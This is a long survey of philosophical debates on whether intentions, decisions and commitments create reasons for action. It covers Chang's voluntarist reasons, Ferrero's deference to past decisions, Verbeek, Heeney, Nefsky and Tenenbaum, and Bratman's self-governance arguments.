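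If your reasons ran out when choosing between careers, it would still seem wrong to toss a coin. Many people go on agonising, hoping to find that they have most reason to take one of the careers. But if your reasons ran out between chicken pie and roast squab for dinner, you would just pick one. Chang denies that the importance of the decision explains the difference, because if your reasons have run out, there is nothing more to discover, however much is at stake.

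Her explanation is that deliberation can have two stages. First you weigh your *given* reasons, which come from facts about the world or from your desires. If these don't settle the choice, you can create a *voluntarist* reason by willing some consideration to be a reason for you. The consideration could be the thrill of performing in a circus, or even your cousin's whim that you should join one. Added to your given reasons, the new reason may give you most reason to become a trapeze artist. People who agonise over careers are deciding which reasons to create, and so partly determining what kind of person they are. Choosing dinner doesn't usually shape people in this way, though it might for a great chef.

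On this view, you will a reason *for* an option rather than simply willing the option. Chang takes this to be an important difference from Raz, who suggests that when your reasons for a banana and a pear run out, you can will to have the banana. She replies that this can't give you most reason to eat the banana unless you count its potassium twice. Willing an option also doesn't always strengthen the case for it. If you must either betray a friend or cause a stranger pain, and you will the stranger's suffering, you may have made that option worse.

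Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, calls the problems with the view that intentions generate reasons "insurmountable". Since an intention is a way of being set on an option, this means she does not defend the naïve explanation. When philosophers list her among those who think intentions can break ties, the tie-breaker they have in mind is better described as a commitment.

Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, illustrates such commitments with the example of Harry, who is $50 short for a theatre ticket. You probably have no reason to give him the money if he is the barista who makes your coffee, but if you are committed to him as your partner, you may have a reason to give him that, or even a kidney. Unlike a promise, this commitment doesn't need anyone else to recognise it. You can make it deliberately, or find after some years together that you already have.

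This is also how committing differs from picking. If you pick a can of soup, you don't stand behind anything about that can. People can enter careers similarly, for instance by going to law school because it is the easiest option. Chang calls this *drifting*. Drifting is rational if the careers are on a par, but it creates no reason. So most everyday decisions, such as which film to see, create no reasons.

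### Can a commitment do more than a stipulation?

It remains mysterious how willing something to be a reason could make it one. Chang compares willing a reason to giving a word a meaning. If you stipulate that "vallume" means "beautiful light that is hidden" and then use the word for something else, you have made a mistake. Similarly, she thinks, if you commit to a consideration being a reason and then neglect it, you are open to criticism.

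She contrasts this with promising. If you promise to wash someone's car, you have a reason to wash it because there is already a principle that people should keep promises. Similarly, if you punch someone in the nose, you have a reason to make amends. You can decide whether to throw the punch, but not whether punches call for amends. With a commitment, there is no such prior principle. The act of will itself makes the consideration a reason, so the reason is "up to you" in a way that the others are not.

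The comparison with words shows that people can create standards at will, but it less clearly shows that they can create reasons. Chang herself points out that the norm among murderous thieves against informing on one another gives nobody a reason to keep silent. A norm gives people reasons only if something justifies it, and one could say the same about a standard that a person makes up for herself. If you stipulate a meaning for "vallume" and later forget it, you have broken your own rule, but you may have had no reason to follow it.

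T. M. Scanlon's tie-breaking view gives the will a smaller role. Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, classes him with the philosophers who think that all reasons depend on normative facts outside us. On such a view, your decision can only be a further fact to which existing reasons apply. For example, people usually get more out of learning one instrument well than out of starting several, so once you have taken up the piano, you may have a reason to continue that you wouldn't have had if you had taken up the violin. Defenders of this view don't have to explain how the will creates reasons, but they do have to identify a suitable existing reason in each case. In Raz's case of the two holidays, there may be no such reason to buy the ticket to Phoenix in the minute after you decide. Brunero has a separate objection to tie-breaking views in general.

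In "The Normative Insignificance of the Will" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Jason Kay denies that willing makes this kind of difference to our reasons. Anyone who agrees needs another explanation of why people agonise over careers, and a fairly simple one starts from something Chang accepts: the more is at stake, the more confident you have to be before you are practically certain. You need to be much surer that you didn't leave a baby in a hot car than that you turned off the lights. If so, people may agonise over careers because they aren't yet certain enough that their reasons have run out, whereas with dinner they soon are. The importance of the decision would then explain the difference after all. Chang can reply that she is describing people who have already reached the higher standard. But it isn't obvious that someone who was that certain, and had nothing left to learn, would still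 be deliberating.

### Ending a commitment at will

Schaab's *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* (2019) raises a difficulty for Chang's view that resembles the one about releasing yourself from a promise to yourself. If something is a reason for you, it must be possible for you to go wrong by ignoring it. But Chang holds that you can end a commitment at will. Suppose you are committed to philosophy, and one morning you stop writing and join the circus. If you ended your commitment by doing this, you didn't act against the reason it had given you, because that reason no longer existed.

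Commitments often have lasting effects that give you reasons to act. For example, if you commit to someone and then marry, you may owe alimony after a divorce. But these are given reasons, like the one Cullity's traveller gets from a ticket he can't return. They don't show that the commitment itself ever created a reason.

Chang has a better reply in cases where people don't know what they are committed to. In one of her examples, Jane sees herself as a free spirit and believes she has most reason to become a painter, but she has, without noticing, willed the financial security of banking to be a reason for her. If she went to art school, she could be acting against a commitment she still had. The same might be true of someone who stays committed to philosophy but is too lazy to write. Schaab's difficulty remains for people who knowingly change their minds.

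His own proposal is that when you commit to something, you hold yourself accountable for doing it and so owe it to yourself to do it. He thinks this implies moral limits on what you can successfully commit to. To show why such limits are needed, he imagines that Jane's given reasons for banking and painting have run out, and that she wills the prospect of disappointing poor loan applicants to be a reason to become a banker. Because banking is a permissible career, Chang's restriction allows this nasty consideration to decide the matter.

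Commitments are also of limited use in Abraham's case because they are easy to end. Suppose he commits himself to obeying God, which gives him most reason to go on to the mountain. Chang says that a commitment doesn't bind you in the future and that you can undo it "even in the next moment". So Abraham can stop being committed when he arrives, and may then turn back. His commitment protects him no better than Broome's requirement did. Likewise, someone who commits to each course in turn could still pay the $50 fee again and again.

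### If in a tie, why not in a near-tie?

Chang needs to limit the power to create reasons, because an unlimited power would lead to the worst kind of bootstrapping. G. A. Cohen objected to Korsgaard that if reasons came from the will, a Mafioso could give himself a reason to kill a rival. Chang answers that the objectionable part is the conclusion that he may do it. In a world where the only practical question is whether to tie shoelaces with a single or a double loop, and the given reasons don't decide it, you could arbitrarily make the symmetry of the double loop a reason for you, and nobody would mind. She therefore keeps the power but restricts it to cases in which given reasons have run out.

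In 2013 Chang stated this restriction more exactly. Given reasons run out in either of two situations:

- Neither option has more reason behind it, and they don't have equal reason behind them either.
- One option has more reason behind it, but there is no determinate answer to how much more.

In the second situation you can create a reason for the worse option, but that reason can never make it as good as the other. Suppose you receive a bonus and have most reason to give it to Oxfam. You can will the extra speed of a new laptop to be a reason to buy one. This narrows the gap between the options, but you should still give the money to Oxfam. If your given reasons had not favoured either option, the same act of will might have given you most reason to buy the laptop.

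Chang's view gives the right results in the standard bootstrapping cases. Bratman's akratic theatregoer can't make the play the better choice, and Broome's traveller can't make it right to go to Paris. Chang also avoids Bratman's problem about small weights, by ruling that a reason created by the will never tips the balance against given reasons. The Mafioso may still have slightly more reason to attack his rival than he had before. She thinks this is harmless, since reasons are easy to come by and this one can't affect what he should do. Many people would rather say that he has no such reason, as they would of Schroeder's axe-murderer.

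The restriction looks less natural when the given reasons change gradually. Suppose philosophy and the circus are on a par, and you create a reason that makes philosophy the better choice for you. The circus then keeps raising its offer by $1,000 a year until your given reasons favour the circus. The reason you created can settle the question in favour of philosophy right up to the last raise, but after that extra $1,000 it can't even put the two careers back on a par. An ordinary weight doesn't behave like this, because one heavy enough to make philosophy clearly better before the last raise should still make some difference to the result after it.

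Chang could compare the created reason to the casting vote of a committee's chair, which decides the matter if the other members split 6 to 6 but isn't used if they split 7 to 5. The casting vote isn't limited in this way because it is weak. The committee's rules give the chair this vote and limit it to ties, and we can ask what purpose those rules serve. But Chang denies that any principle or purpose gives us our power to create reasons, so she can't explain its limits in the same way.

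She instead compares given reasons to physical facts. We can't will away a wall in front of us, and she thinks we similarly have to act within the bounds that given reasons set. This explains why nobody can remove a given reason by an act of will, but not why someone who can add a reason on the other side can never add enough to outweigh it.

Chang's account of exact ties is also surprising. By 2020 she required only that the given reasons be *incommensurable*, meaning that no scale of units measures their strength. If all that matters is the number of lives you save, saving five is exactly five times as good as saving one, and she thinks the will can't create a reason in such a case. It can't in an exact tie either, because the comparison is equally precise. So the ass can't create a reason to eat the left bale, and you can't create one to take a particular can of soup, even though the given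 reasons leave it completely open what to do. Yet she thinks the will can create a reason against giving to Oxfam, where the given reasons have already settled the matter.

Chang accepts that her view would never apply if all values could be measured in precise units. Weights of 10 and 9 make the bootstrapping objection easy to state, but if they are taken literally, nobody facing that choice can create a reason. She thinks real choices are rarely like that. If she is right, people can often create reasons, but not ones that improve the case for a decision that was a mistake when they made it.

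## Deferring to one's earlier decisions, 2010 onward

People make most decisions because one option seems better, not to break a tie. If you decided yesterday to ring a colleague today, you probably thought there was more reason to ring than not to. Today you may just remember the decision and ring without going over those reasons again, just as you might take the pills your doctor prescribes without reading the research on them. Some philosophers think a decision has authority because it lets you rely on thinking you have already done.

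### Excluding a reason and outweighing it

The main idea comes from Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), which treats decisions, like commands and rules, as sources of exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Verbeek's example in *On the Normativity of Intentions* helps show how this differs from adding another reason to be weighed against the rest. Phone companies kept calling him at dinnertime to persuade him to switch providers. He was busy cooking and feeding his children and couldn't judge the offers properly, so he decided not to do that kind of business over the phone.

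Suppose a caller now offers him a new contract. The money he would save has a weight of 8 in favour of accepting, and the contract's drawbacks have a weight of 5 against. If his decision adds 4 to the case for refusing, he should refuse, because 9 is more than 8. But he would have to work out the weights to know this, which he can't do well at dinnertime. If his decision is an exclusionary reason, he should ignore the offer's merits, whatever they are, and hang up.

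The two views also differ on an evening when his children are away and he has plenty of time. He no longer has a reason to ignore the offer's merits, so on the exclusionary view he should compare 8 with 5 and accept. If the decision had a weight of 4, it would still count against accepting, and he would have to turn down a good contract just because he had once decided to.

An exclusionary reason doesn't by itself favour any particular act, so Raz also described *protected reasons*, which combine a reason to do something with a reason to disregard some of the reasons against it.

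### Pills, threats and ties

Ferrero (2006), in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, imagines a philosopher who wants to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture to illustrate a point about intentional action. She could take a pill that will make her convulse at the right moment and knock over the inkpot, hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill the ink, or simply decide to spill it.

If she takes the pill, she won't be in control of her movements when the ink spills. If she hires the killer, she will choose to spill the ink, but to stay alive rather than for the reason it seemed a good idea. Ferrero calls this manipulation, even though she does it to herself. If she just carries out her decision, she will spill the ink because it illustrates her point. Ferrero wants to explain how her decision can influence what she does tomorrow without forcing or manipulating her.

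In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor* (2010), Ferrero argues that the usual explanations fail, including the one that a decision gives you a new incentive, as in Pink's example of the hotel deposits. Ferrero agrees that such incentives often work, but thinks they have more in common with the hired killer than with an ordinary decision. They also lead to bootstrapping, because the incentive can remain after you see that the decision was wrong, whereas an ordinary decision loses its force when you change your mind.

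Another explanation is that decisions break ties. Suppose two routes to a party are equally good, and you have offered a friend a lift. He doesn't mind which way you go, but he needs to know where to wait. You privately choose route A. You can then tell him you will come by route B without making a mistake, though it would be a mistake to take route A after telling him that. Ferrero concludes that your private choice never had any authority. Until you speak to your friend or reach the place where the routes divide, you can change your mind as often as you like. After that, what matters is what you told him or which road you are on. Ferrero adds that tie-breaking couldn't be the full explanation anyway, because many decisions don't concern ties.

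Ferrero also finds Broome's requirement to carry out an intention unless you repudiate it unsatisfying. Broome explains why an intention lasts until you repudiate it by appealing to people's causal tendency to do what they intend. Ferrero replies that if only this tendency connects your decision with your act, the decision works like a lit fuse, and you exercise your reason only when you interrupt the process. One could say instead that it is inconsistent not to act on your decision, but one would then have to explain why it is inconsistent not to do today what you decided to do last week, since people can change their minds without being irrational.

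### Dividing the work of deliberation

Jean-Paul Sartre described a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop, but who realises at his next chance to gamble that his resolution is now only a memory. Ferrero thinks such a memory can matter because people divide the work of deliberation between their earlier and later selves. When the time comes to act, you can normally treat your memory of a decision as a substitute for the decision you would make now if you deliberated again.

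On his view, a past decision gives you a *maximally protected* reason. This is a reason to do what you decided, together with a reason to disregard all other reasons for and against doing it. Once you accept the decision, you only have to act. You can accept it without having heard of protected reasons, because people usually accept their past decisions just by not questioning them.

Ferrero holds that a decision gives you a valid reason of this kind only under four conditions:

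1. You weren't suffering from a defect such as irrationality or weakness of will when you made it.
2. Your conditions for deliberating were good enough then, and they are no better now.
3. You deliberated from the standpoint you have now, which consists of your present cares, values and preferences.
4. You can reasonably expect that you would reach the same conclusion again if you deliberated under conditions as good as you had then.

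Ferrero asks what you would conclude if you deliberated again while as calm and well informed as you were when you made the decision. Asking what you would conclude *now* gives the wrong result when your situation has got worse. Suppose you planned a route across an unfamiliar city at home, with a map. You are now late and stuck in traffic, and if you thought about it again you would probably choose a worse route. That makes you need the route you planned at home more, and gives you no reason to distrust it.

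Your earlier self doesn't have to be better placed to decide than you are, though. Deliberating again under exactly the same conditions would take effort, and you could expect no improvement. This is why he thinks people are entitled to accept their past decisions by default.

Several things can defeat this entitlement. You might discover that you remember the decision wrongly, or that you made a serious error in your original reasoning. You might now have much more time and information than you did. Or an event such as a catastrophe might change your priorities. New information doesn't automatically defeat the entitlement, because people often have to stop deliberating while they know there is more to learn. If you chose a hotel after reading thirty reviews, you don't have to reopen the question when somebody posts another, but you do if you learn that the hotel has burned down.

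You can look into a doubt without reconsidering the decision. If you check your earlier reasoning for errors, find none and go ahead, you are still acting on your original decision. It can even be reasonable to ignore certain doubts as a policy. If you always have doubts before giving a lecture and they nearly always turn out to be groundless, you can decide to disregard them, even though you know that one day they might be justified.

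### A substitute for reasons

Ferrero thinks his view avoids bootstrapping because the decision only stands in for the reasons behind it. Broome's traveller has found that he misjudged the reasons for going to Paris, so he can't rely on his decision to go. The theatregoer can't rely on hers because she made it out of weakness of will. When a decision turns out to be unreliable, you can set it aside. You don't have to undo its effects, as you would have to if you had hired a killer.

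A calm and consistent poisoner is harder to deal with. He planned his uncle's murder carefully, his values haven't changed, and he would reach the same conclusion if he thought it through again. He seems to meet all four conditions, so his decision seems to give him a reason to kill his uncle. Ferrero recognises that someone can be justified in relying on an earlier decision and still be open to criticism because the decision was wrong. But then the four conditions seem to settle when it is rational to rely on a decision rather than when the decision counts in favour of the act.

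He also accepts that people who could always deliberate perfectly would have no use for reasons of this kind, because they could see for themselves what to do each time. This makes a past decision rather like a road sign to Oxford, which is useful if you don't know the way but doesn't make Oxford any more worth visiting. Suppose your reasons for ringing your colleague have a weight of 10 and your reasons against have a weight of 6. If you remember only that you decided to ring, you can infer that the balance favoured ringing. If you then remember the reasons as well, the balance is still 10 to 6, because the decision adds no weight of its own.

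So Ferrero can explain why it makes sense to act on a decision when you no longer have the reasons for it in mind. He doesn't show, and doesn't need to show, that the decision adds anything to those reasons.

### Trust and temptation

In a 2003 paper that Ferrero discusses, Hinchman had also argued that past decisions pre-empt further deliberation, but he based this on trust, so it matters whether your earlier self was trustworthy. He argued that evidence that you would decide the same way again is not enough. Suppose you know from long experience that whenever someone offers you another drink, you decide to have it. This is excellent evidence about what you would decide, but it doesn't justify having the drink.

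Ferrero agrees about the drink, and his conditions rule out decisions that come from irrationality or weakness of will. But he thinks an appeal to trust leaves the main question open, because we still need to know what makes an earlier self trustworthy.

In 2010 Hinchman distinguished two kinds of authority. When you judge that you ought to practise the piano tonight, you claim *deliberative* authority, and other people can challenge you to justify the judgement. When you then form the intention to practise, you claim *executive* authority, which concerns only your relation to yourself. He thinks an intention has to make sense to you when you look back after acting and consider how the self who decided was related to the self who followed through. He uses this to turn Bratman's no-regret condition into a condition about self-trust.

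Ferrero thinks a decision about the future has authority only because of the assessment behind it, whereas Hinchman thinks that when you choose, you claim a further authority that you don't claim just by judging. Hinchman's view would help explain why thinking you ought to practise is not enough. But if this further authority gave you a reason to practise, Hinchman would have to answer the bootstrapping objection directly.

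Temptation makes it harder to decide which self to trust, since it can change what people think as well as what they want. Richard Holton discusses this problem in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). Suppose a woman resolves in the morning not to drink at a party. Once there, she begins to think that one drink would be fine and that she was too strict. If she reopened the question, she would decide to drink, and given how things now seem to her, that decision might be rational. Holton thinks it can still be rational for her not to reopen it. People make resolutions to withstand such changes, and they generally do better if they have a habit of not reconsidering them when tempted.

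In his 2006 paper, Ferrero lists an earlier article by Holton among the views that treat decisions as *precommitments*, devices like the hired killer that change your options or their consequences. This description doesn't seem to fit the woman at the party. She refuses to think about the question again, which leaves the drink as attractive as it was, whereas taking a drug that made alcohol sickening would have made drinking worse for her.

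Smart's complaint about rule-worship applies to Holton too, since there could be a party where having a drink would be better. But the woman has a reason to distrust her judgement there, and the person who sees at the theatre door that another show is better may not. Her resolution is still not a reason to stay sober. She had reasons for staying sober when she made it, and if they were good, she still has them.

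### What it costs to think again

People with no reason to distrust themselves may also do well not to reconsider a decision, as in Bratman's case of the expensive theatre tickets. There the gain from switching was certain, but usually there is only a chance of finding something better. Suppose reconsidering a decision would itself make you worse off by 3, but might reveal an option that is better by 20. If it doesn't, you will carry on as planned.

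| Chance of finding the better option | Expected gain | Cost of reconsidering | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 15% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | +1 |

At 5% you should leave the question closed, and at 20% you should reopen it.

A reason not to reconsider a decision is not a reason to carry it out. Suppose a friend who has looked into the matter tells you that another option is better by 2. You lose nothing by listening to her or by switching, so you should switch. But if the 3 you save by not deliberating were a reason to do what you decided, it would outweigh the 2, and switching would be a mistake.

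A reason not to reconsider also doesn't explain why you should do what you decided, since you could avoid deliberating just as well by choosing at random. Your original option is normally a better choice than a random one because you had good reasons for choosing it. This is also why the chance of finding something better may be as low as 5%. If you had chosen by sticking a pin in a list, the chance might be 50%, and it would be worth giving up 3 for an expected gain of 10. So the calculation depends on the quality of the earlier deliberation, which Ferrero emphasises.

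People rely on habits because they can't do this calculation every time. In their 1988 design for an artificial agent, Bratman, Israel and Pollack instead used a filter with two parts. One part screens out options that are incompatible with the agent's existing plans. The other part, an override, readmits options that show signs that they may be especially important. The agent then deliberates about the readmitted option and the plan it conflicts with, rather than adopting the option automatically.

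Suppose 100 incompatible options turn up, 90 with a 5% chance of being better by 20 and 10 with a 20% chance. If the agent deliberates about all of them, it can expect to lose 180 on the first group and gain 10 on the second, for a net loss of 170. If it deliberates about none, it gains and loses nothing. If the override readmits only the second group, the agent can expect to gain 10. The designers therefore have to decide how sensitive to make the override, because an agent can waste time by reconsidering too readily or miss good opportunities by hardly ever reconsidering.

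### Verbeek on authority over oneself

Verbeek goes further than Ferrero. He thinks that decisions sometimes do bring reasons into existence, and that philosophers have an exaggerated fear of bootstrapping.

In *On the Normativity of Intentions*, Raz compares a decision to a command from a legitimate authority. If a parliament sets the rate of a sales tax, people have a reason to pay that rate because the parliament chose it, and they would have had a reason to pay a slightly different rate if it had chosen that one. Raz calls such reasons *content-independent*. The parliament's powers are limited, so it can't give people reasons to do just anything, but it has some discretion within those limits.

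A doctor has a similar authority because of what she knows. If she prescribes the drug sumatriptan for your migraine, Verbeek thinks you have a reason to take it because she prescribed it, even if another drug would have been a little better for you. But if she prescribed large daily doses of heroin, you would have no reason to take them. He thinks his decision about dinnertime calls has the same kind of authority, because he was in a better position to judge when he made it. If he had decided to throw the phone out of the window the next time a salesman rang, that decision would have had no authority.

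A decision to poison your uncle would presumably also be outside the limits. The traveller who discovers his mistake about Paris now knows more than he did when he decided to go, so his decision no longer has authority either. The view gives the right results in the standard cases.

It is less clear that the decision is itself a reason in the remaining cases. If you were a migraine specialist and knew everything your doctor does, her prescription would add nothing to the case for taking the drug. The prescription seems to be evidence of your reasons, like the road sign. Verbeek's decision also works rather like a weight, because he says he could revise it for a really good offer, but the offer would have to be better than if he had never decided. If so, he ought to refuse some offers only because of his decision. He can reply that this is harmless because he doesn't trust his own estimate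 of an offer at dinnertime, but then the distrust explains why he should refuse, without any new reason.

Verbeek's other example doesn't depend on anyone knowing more than anyone else. A mother has one treat to give and two equally deserving children, Alice and Bill. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Alice if it lands heads and to Bill if tails. It lands heads. The children are still equally deserving, but it would now be unfair to give the treat to Bill. She could just as fairly have decided to give it to Bill on heads. So her decision seems to have given her a new reason, not merely evidence of some other reason.

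This is a convincing example of a decision that matters, but it works like Cullity's case of people who vote on what to do together. The mother already had a reason to treat her children fairly, and tossing a coin is fair only if she decides what heads will mean before the toss and then sticks to it. The example supports Verbeek's claim that decisions can create reasons within limits set by other reasons. It doesn't show that ordinary decisions usually create reasons, since most don't involve a duty of fairness.

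### Preserving a justification

Matthew Heeney thinks that if you rationally decide to do something, you are *entitled* to do it when the time comes, because the process leading from your deliberation to your act preserves the justification you had at the start. His explanation doesn't require decisions to give people reasons of any kind, even exclusionary ones.

Suppose you learned from a reliable notice that a shop closes at six, and you still remember the closing time but have forgotten the notice. Your belief is still justified, but remembering the time isn't further evidence of when the shop closes. Similarly, if you had good reasons to ring your colleague, your decision to do so can keep the call justified without adding to the reasons for it.

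This fits the bootstrapping objection well. The akratic theatregoer had no justification for deciding to go to the play, so there is nothing for the decision to preserve. Heeney's view also doesn't require a further reason to rely on your earlier self, whereas Ferrero's requires some warrant for thinking that you were unbiased and that your situation hasn't improved. But Heeney's view helps less when a justified decision has gone out of date. We still need to know which changes are big enough to end the entitlement, and Ferrero's list of what defeats a past decision would be a natural place to look.

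### Whether there was a problem to solve

Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, doubt that there was ever a puzzle about how people can act on past decisions without losing their autonomy. In their example, you look at a menu over breakfast and decide to have an avocado burrito at Taco Hut for lunch. At noon you walk there and order it. Philosophers have worried that you are just following orders from your earlier self, and some have argued that you act freely only if your decision gave you a reason to go.

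David Velleman thinks decisions must give our later selves reasons if we are to control our future behaviour without taking control away from those later selves. Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that, on this view, if you decided to eat a burrito because it would be delicious, you would then eat it partly for the wrong reason, to preserve your control over your own life.

They also doubt that giving people reasons is enough to leave them free. A robber who threatens to shoot you gives you a reason to hand over your wallet. Requirements of coherence don't avoid this problem. Suppose I want you to do my laundry, but you are planning to clean your house thoroughly. I scatter my dirty clothes on your floor and block the doors so that you can't get rid of them. To stay coherent, you now have to either wash my clothes or give up your plan, but I have obviously manipulated you.

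They think Ferrero's view escapes this objection, because you defer to your earlier self only if you think it deliberated well. But they object that he makes carrying out a decision too much like following expert advice. That description fits an unusual case. Suppose you decide to sign up for Tai Chi classes, and a stray baseball immediately knocks you unconscious. You wake up without the intention. Later you remember that you made the decision but not why, and you sign up because of that memory. Normally, though, you still have the intention and act on it, without consulting a memory of your decision.

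The burrito example also doesn't seem to meet Ferrero's conditions. At noon you probably know better what you would like for lunch than you did at breakfast, and you may know that you often change your mind when you reconsider. Yet you are acting freely if you just go to Taco Hut, and there would be nothing wrong with reconsidering on the way. Nefsky and Tenenbaum point out that this might be no worse a use of your mind than humming "The Wheels on the Bus". If reconsidering has no downside, even a 5% chance of finding something better is worth having, which supports their point.

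Their own answer is that you are free when you carry out your decision because *you* made it. The worry about taking orders makes sense only if your earlier self is a different agent from you. But a different agent couldn't form an intention for you to carry out. Once we accept that the same person decides at breakfast and eats at noon, acting on a decision four hours later is no more puzzling than acting on it at once.

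Ferrero can reply that people can manipulate themselves, as the philosopher who hires a killer does. But Nefsky and Tenenbaum can answer that her case is different, because she spills the ink because of the threat, whereas someone who goes to lunch as planned is acting on the intention they formed.

If they are right, our ability to act freely on our decisions doesn't show that decisions give us reasons, though they allow that some other argument might. Their answer also doesn't settle whether a decision is worth carrying out. The poisoner acts on his own decision just as much as you do when you go to Taco Hut, but he has no reason to kill his uncle.

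## Bratman's appeal to self-governance and the dispute over persistence, 2009 onward

Bratman came to think that someone who carries out her own decisions governs her own life, and that this can give her a reason to keep her plans coherent. He had pressed the bootstrapping objection in the 1980s, but he was now willing to accept a limited form of bootstrapping.

Bratman argues in *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) that people normally have a reason, on the particular occasion, to make their intentions consistent and to intend the means to their ends. His earlier defence of these demands had shown at most that a general habit of meeting them is useful. He rejects Raz and Kolodny's view that there is not always a reason to meet them, and Setiya's view that requirements on belief explain them.

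### Where a person stands

Bratman takes from Harry Frankfurt the idea that there can be a fact about where a person stands. On Bratman's account, you govern yourself when your practical standpoint guides what you do. Your standpoint includes your plans and your policies about how much weight to give various considerations. This lets him explain self-governance without positing a little person in the head who directs it. But a standpoint can guide you only if it is coherent enough for there to be a fact about where you stand.

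Brunero, in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, gives an everyday example of someone whose plans are incoherent. His son intends to go for a bike ride. The boy believes that he will go only if he finishes his chores, and that he will finish them only if he intends to, but he doesn't intend to. On Bratman's view, there is no fact about where he stands on the bike ride. The argument runs roughly as follows:

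1. You govern yourself in pursuing an end only if there is a fact about where you stand on it.
2. If you intend an end but don't intend what you believe to be a necessary means, there is no such fact.
3. You have a reason to govern yourself.
4. If you have a reason to do something, you have a reason to do whatever is necessary for it.
5. So you have a reason not to intend an end without intending what you believe to be a necessary means.

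This is a reason to avoid a combination of attitudes, as in Broome's wide requirement. The boy can act on it by deciding to do his chores or by giving up the ride, so it doesn't yet favour the chores.

Setiya argued that if people have a reason to be coherent, an intention can sometimes give them a reason to act. Suppose a man is so obsessed with poisoning his uncle that he can't give up his intention to do it. He can then become coherent only by intending to buy poison. If he has a reason to be coherent, he seems to have a reason to buy poison, just because he is stuck with an intention to use it.

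Bratman's answer depends on why the man can't give up the intention. If the cause is a compulsion, he can't govern himself in this matter, so the reason to govern oneself doesn't apply. But Frankfurt also described *volitional necessity*, in which people can't bring themselves to do something because of what they care about most. Suppose a mother can't bring herself to stop looking for her missing son. Her inability comes from her own standpoint, so she can govern herself only by taking the means to find him. In a case like this, Bratman accepts that an existing intention can help give someone a reason to take the means.

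### Testing the premises

Brunero's first objection is that someone can be incoherent and still have a place where they stand. His son might be wholeheartedly in favour of the bike ride and simply not have got round to forming the intention to do his chores. If so, premise 2 is false, and Bratman's reason is missing in some of the cases it was meant to cover.

Brunero also argues that the approach produces reasons where there shouldn't be any. In his example, Sally would find a career in philosophy fulfilling, but a job in Silicon Valley would let her give much more to charities she cares about. She identifies with both aims and is ambivalent. On Frankfurt's account, it isn't settled where she stands, so Bratman's argument seems to give her a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent. Yet she has good reasons for her ambivalence, and nothing seems wrong with her.

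Frankfurt would disagree, because he thinks ambivalence is as irrational as having contradictory beliefs and says it stops people from achieving their goals. Brunero replies that Sally could become a successful philosopher while still regretting the money she can't give away. Bratman might say that her decision settles where she stands on what to do, whatever she still feels. That would deal with Sally's case, but it would make the first objection harder to answer, because the boy has also made a decision about the bike ride.

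Premise 3 is that self-governance is worth having. *Normativity and self-relations* (2014) compares Bratman's argument with one of Velleman's, on which incoherence makes you less intelligible to yourself. Both arguments are meant to explain why coherence matters by showing that it is necessary for something else that matters. This improves on the claim that coherence is valuable for its own sake, which Kolodny had doubted, because self-governance is much more plausibly worth having than coherence itself.

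Premise 4 recalls the dispute between Raz and Schroeder about whether reasons pass from ends to means, but Bratman needs a weaker claim than the one they disputed. If his account is right, coherence is necessary for self-governance. Buying poison is only one of several ways to be coherent, so someone could accept this premise and still agree with Rippon that reasons don't pass to every way of satisfying them. Buying poison becomes a problem for Bratman only if the poisoner can't give up his plan, because it would then be necessary for coherence.

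### Iago

Bratman himself worries about Iago, the villain of *Othello*, who sets out to ruin Othello by convincing him that his wife is unfaithful. Unlike the akratic theatregoer, Iago doesn't think his plan is a mistake. He knows what he wants and pursues it carefully. If there is always a reason to govern oneself, Iago has a reason to keep his plot coherent. And if his hatred is so central to him that he can't give up the plot, he has a reason to get the handkerchief he needs as false evidence.

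One could accept this and add that much stronger reasons defeat it. That works for Iago, since a small reason could hardly make it right to destroy two innocent people. But suppose someone wants to play a nasty trick, and the reasons against it only slightly outweigh the fun. A small reason of self-governance could then be enough to justify the trick, which is what Bratman originally found so odd about treating intentions as reasons.

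Alternatively, self-governance might be valuable only under certain conditions. Brunero mentions that hedonists sometimes say this about pleasure, to avoid counting a sadist's enjoyment as good. If we say the same about self-governance, Iago has no reason to keep his plot coherent. But he would still seem irrational if he kept plotting but never bothered about the handkerchief.

Bratman claims only that there is *normally* a reason of self-governance, so he can treat Iago as an exception and say that the demand for coherence still applies to Iago even though Iago has no reason to meet it. But then something else must explain why Iago is irrational. The bootstrapping objection gets much of its force from cases in which the agent has a bad end, where the appeal to self-governance helps least.

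### Governing a life over time

In "Time, Rationality, and Self-Governance" (2012), Bratman extended his approach to people who change their minds. His main example is Sartre's case of a young man in occupied France choosing between staying with his mother and joining the Free French.

Suppose the young man decides to stay. Later he reconsiders and decides to fight, though he has learned nothing new and still thinks neither option is better. Each decision expresses something he values, so he seems to govern himself each time. But Bratman thinks the young man governs his life less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision, and calls this kind of switching *shuffling*. Abraham does something similar if he turns back at the mountain.

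The 2012 argument was that plans have the function of settling what to do and so of connecting our actions over time. A planner governs her life over time when her plans do this, and shuffling interrupts it. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, written for his collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman (2017) accepts that this argument is inconclusive. He now sees that one could say plans have this function only while we think the reasons strongly favour them, and the young man never thought the reasons strongly favoured staying with his mother.

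Bratman's new argument compares governing your life over time with acting with other people. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it partly because of the other's intention. They also respond to each other and make their detailed plans fit. Similarly, when you decide this morning how to answer certain questions in tonight's interview, you count on still having that intention tonight. In the evening you follow through on it, filling in the details to fit what you have already worked out.

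The comparison is only partial, because what you do this morning can influence what you do tonight, but not the reverse. Bratman points out that the generations who build a cathedral are in the same position and still act together. He disagrees with Edward McClennen's suggestion that your earlier and later selves make a bargain, because the earlier self won't be around to respond if the later one breaks it.

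If the young man shuffles, he isn't acting together with his earlier self. But people who don't act together aren't necessarily doing anything wrong, so Bratman also needs to explain why this matters to the young man. Bratman does so by considering temptation.

Suppose you are in the position of Holton's partygoer, except that you have resolved to stop at one glass. If you stick to one glass, you act against your present view of what to do, but if you drink more, you break the connection with your earlier plan. So it seems you can't fully govern yourself either way, yet exercising willpower looks like a central example of self-governance.

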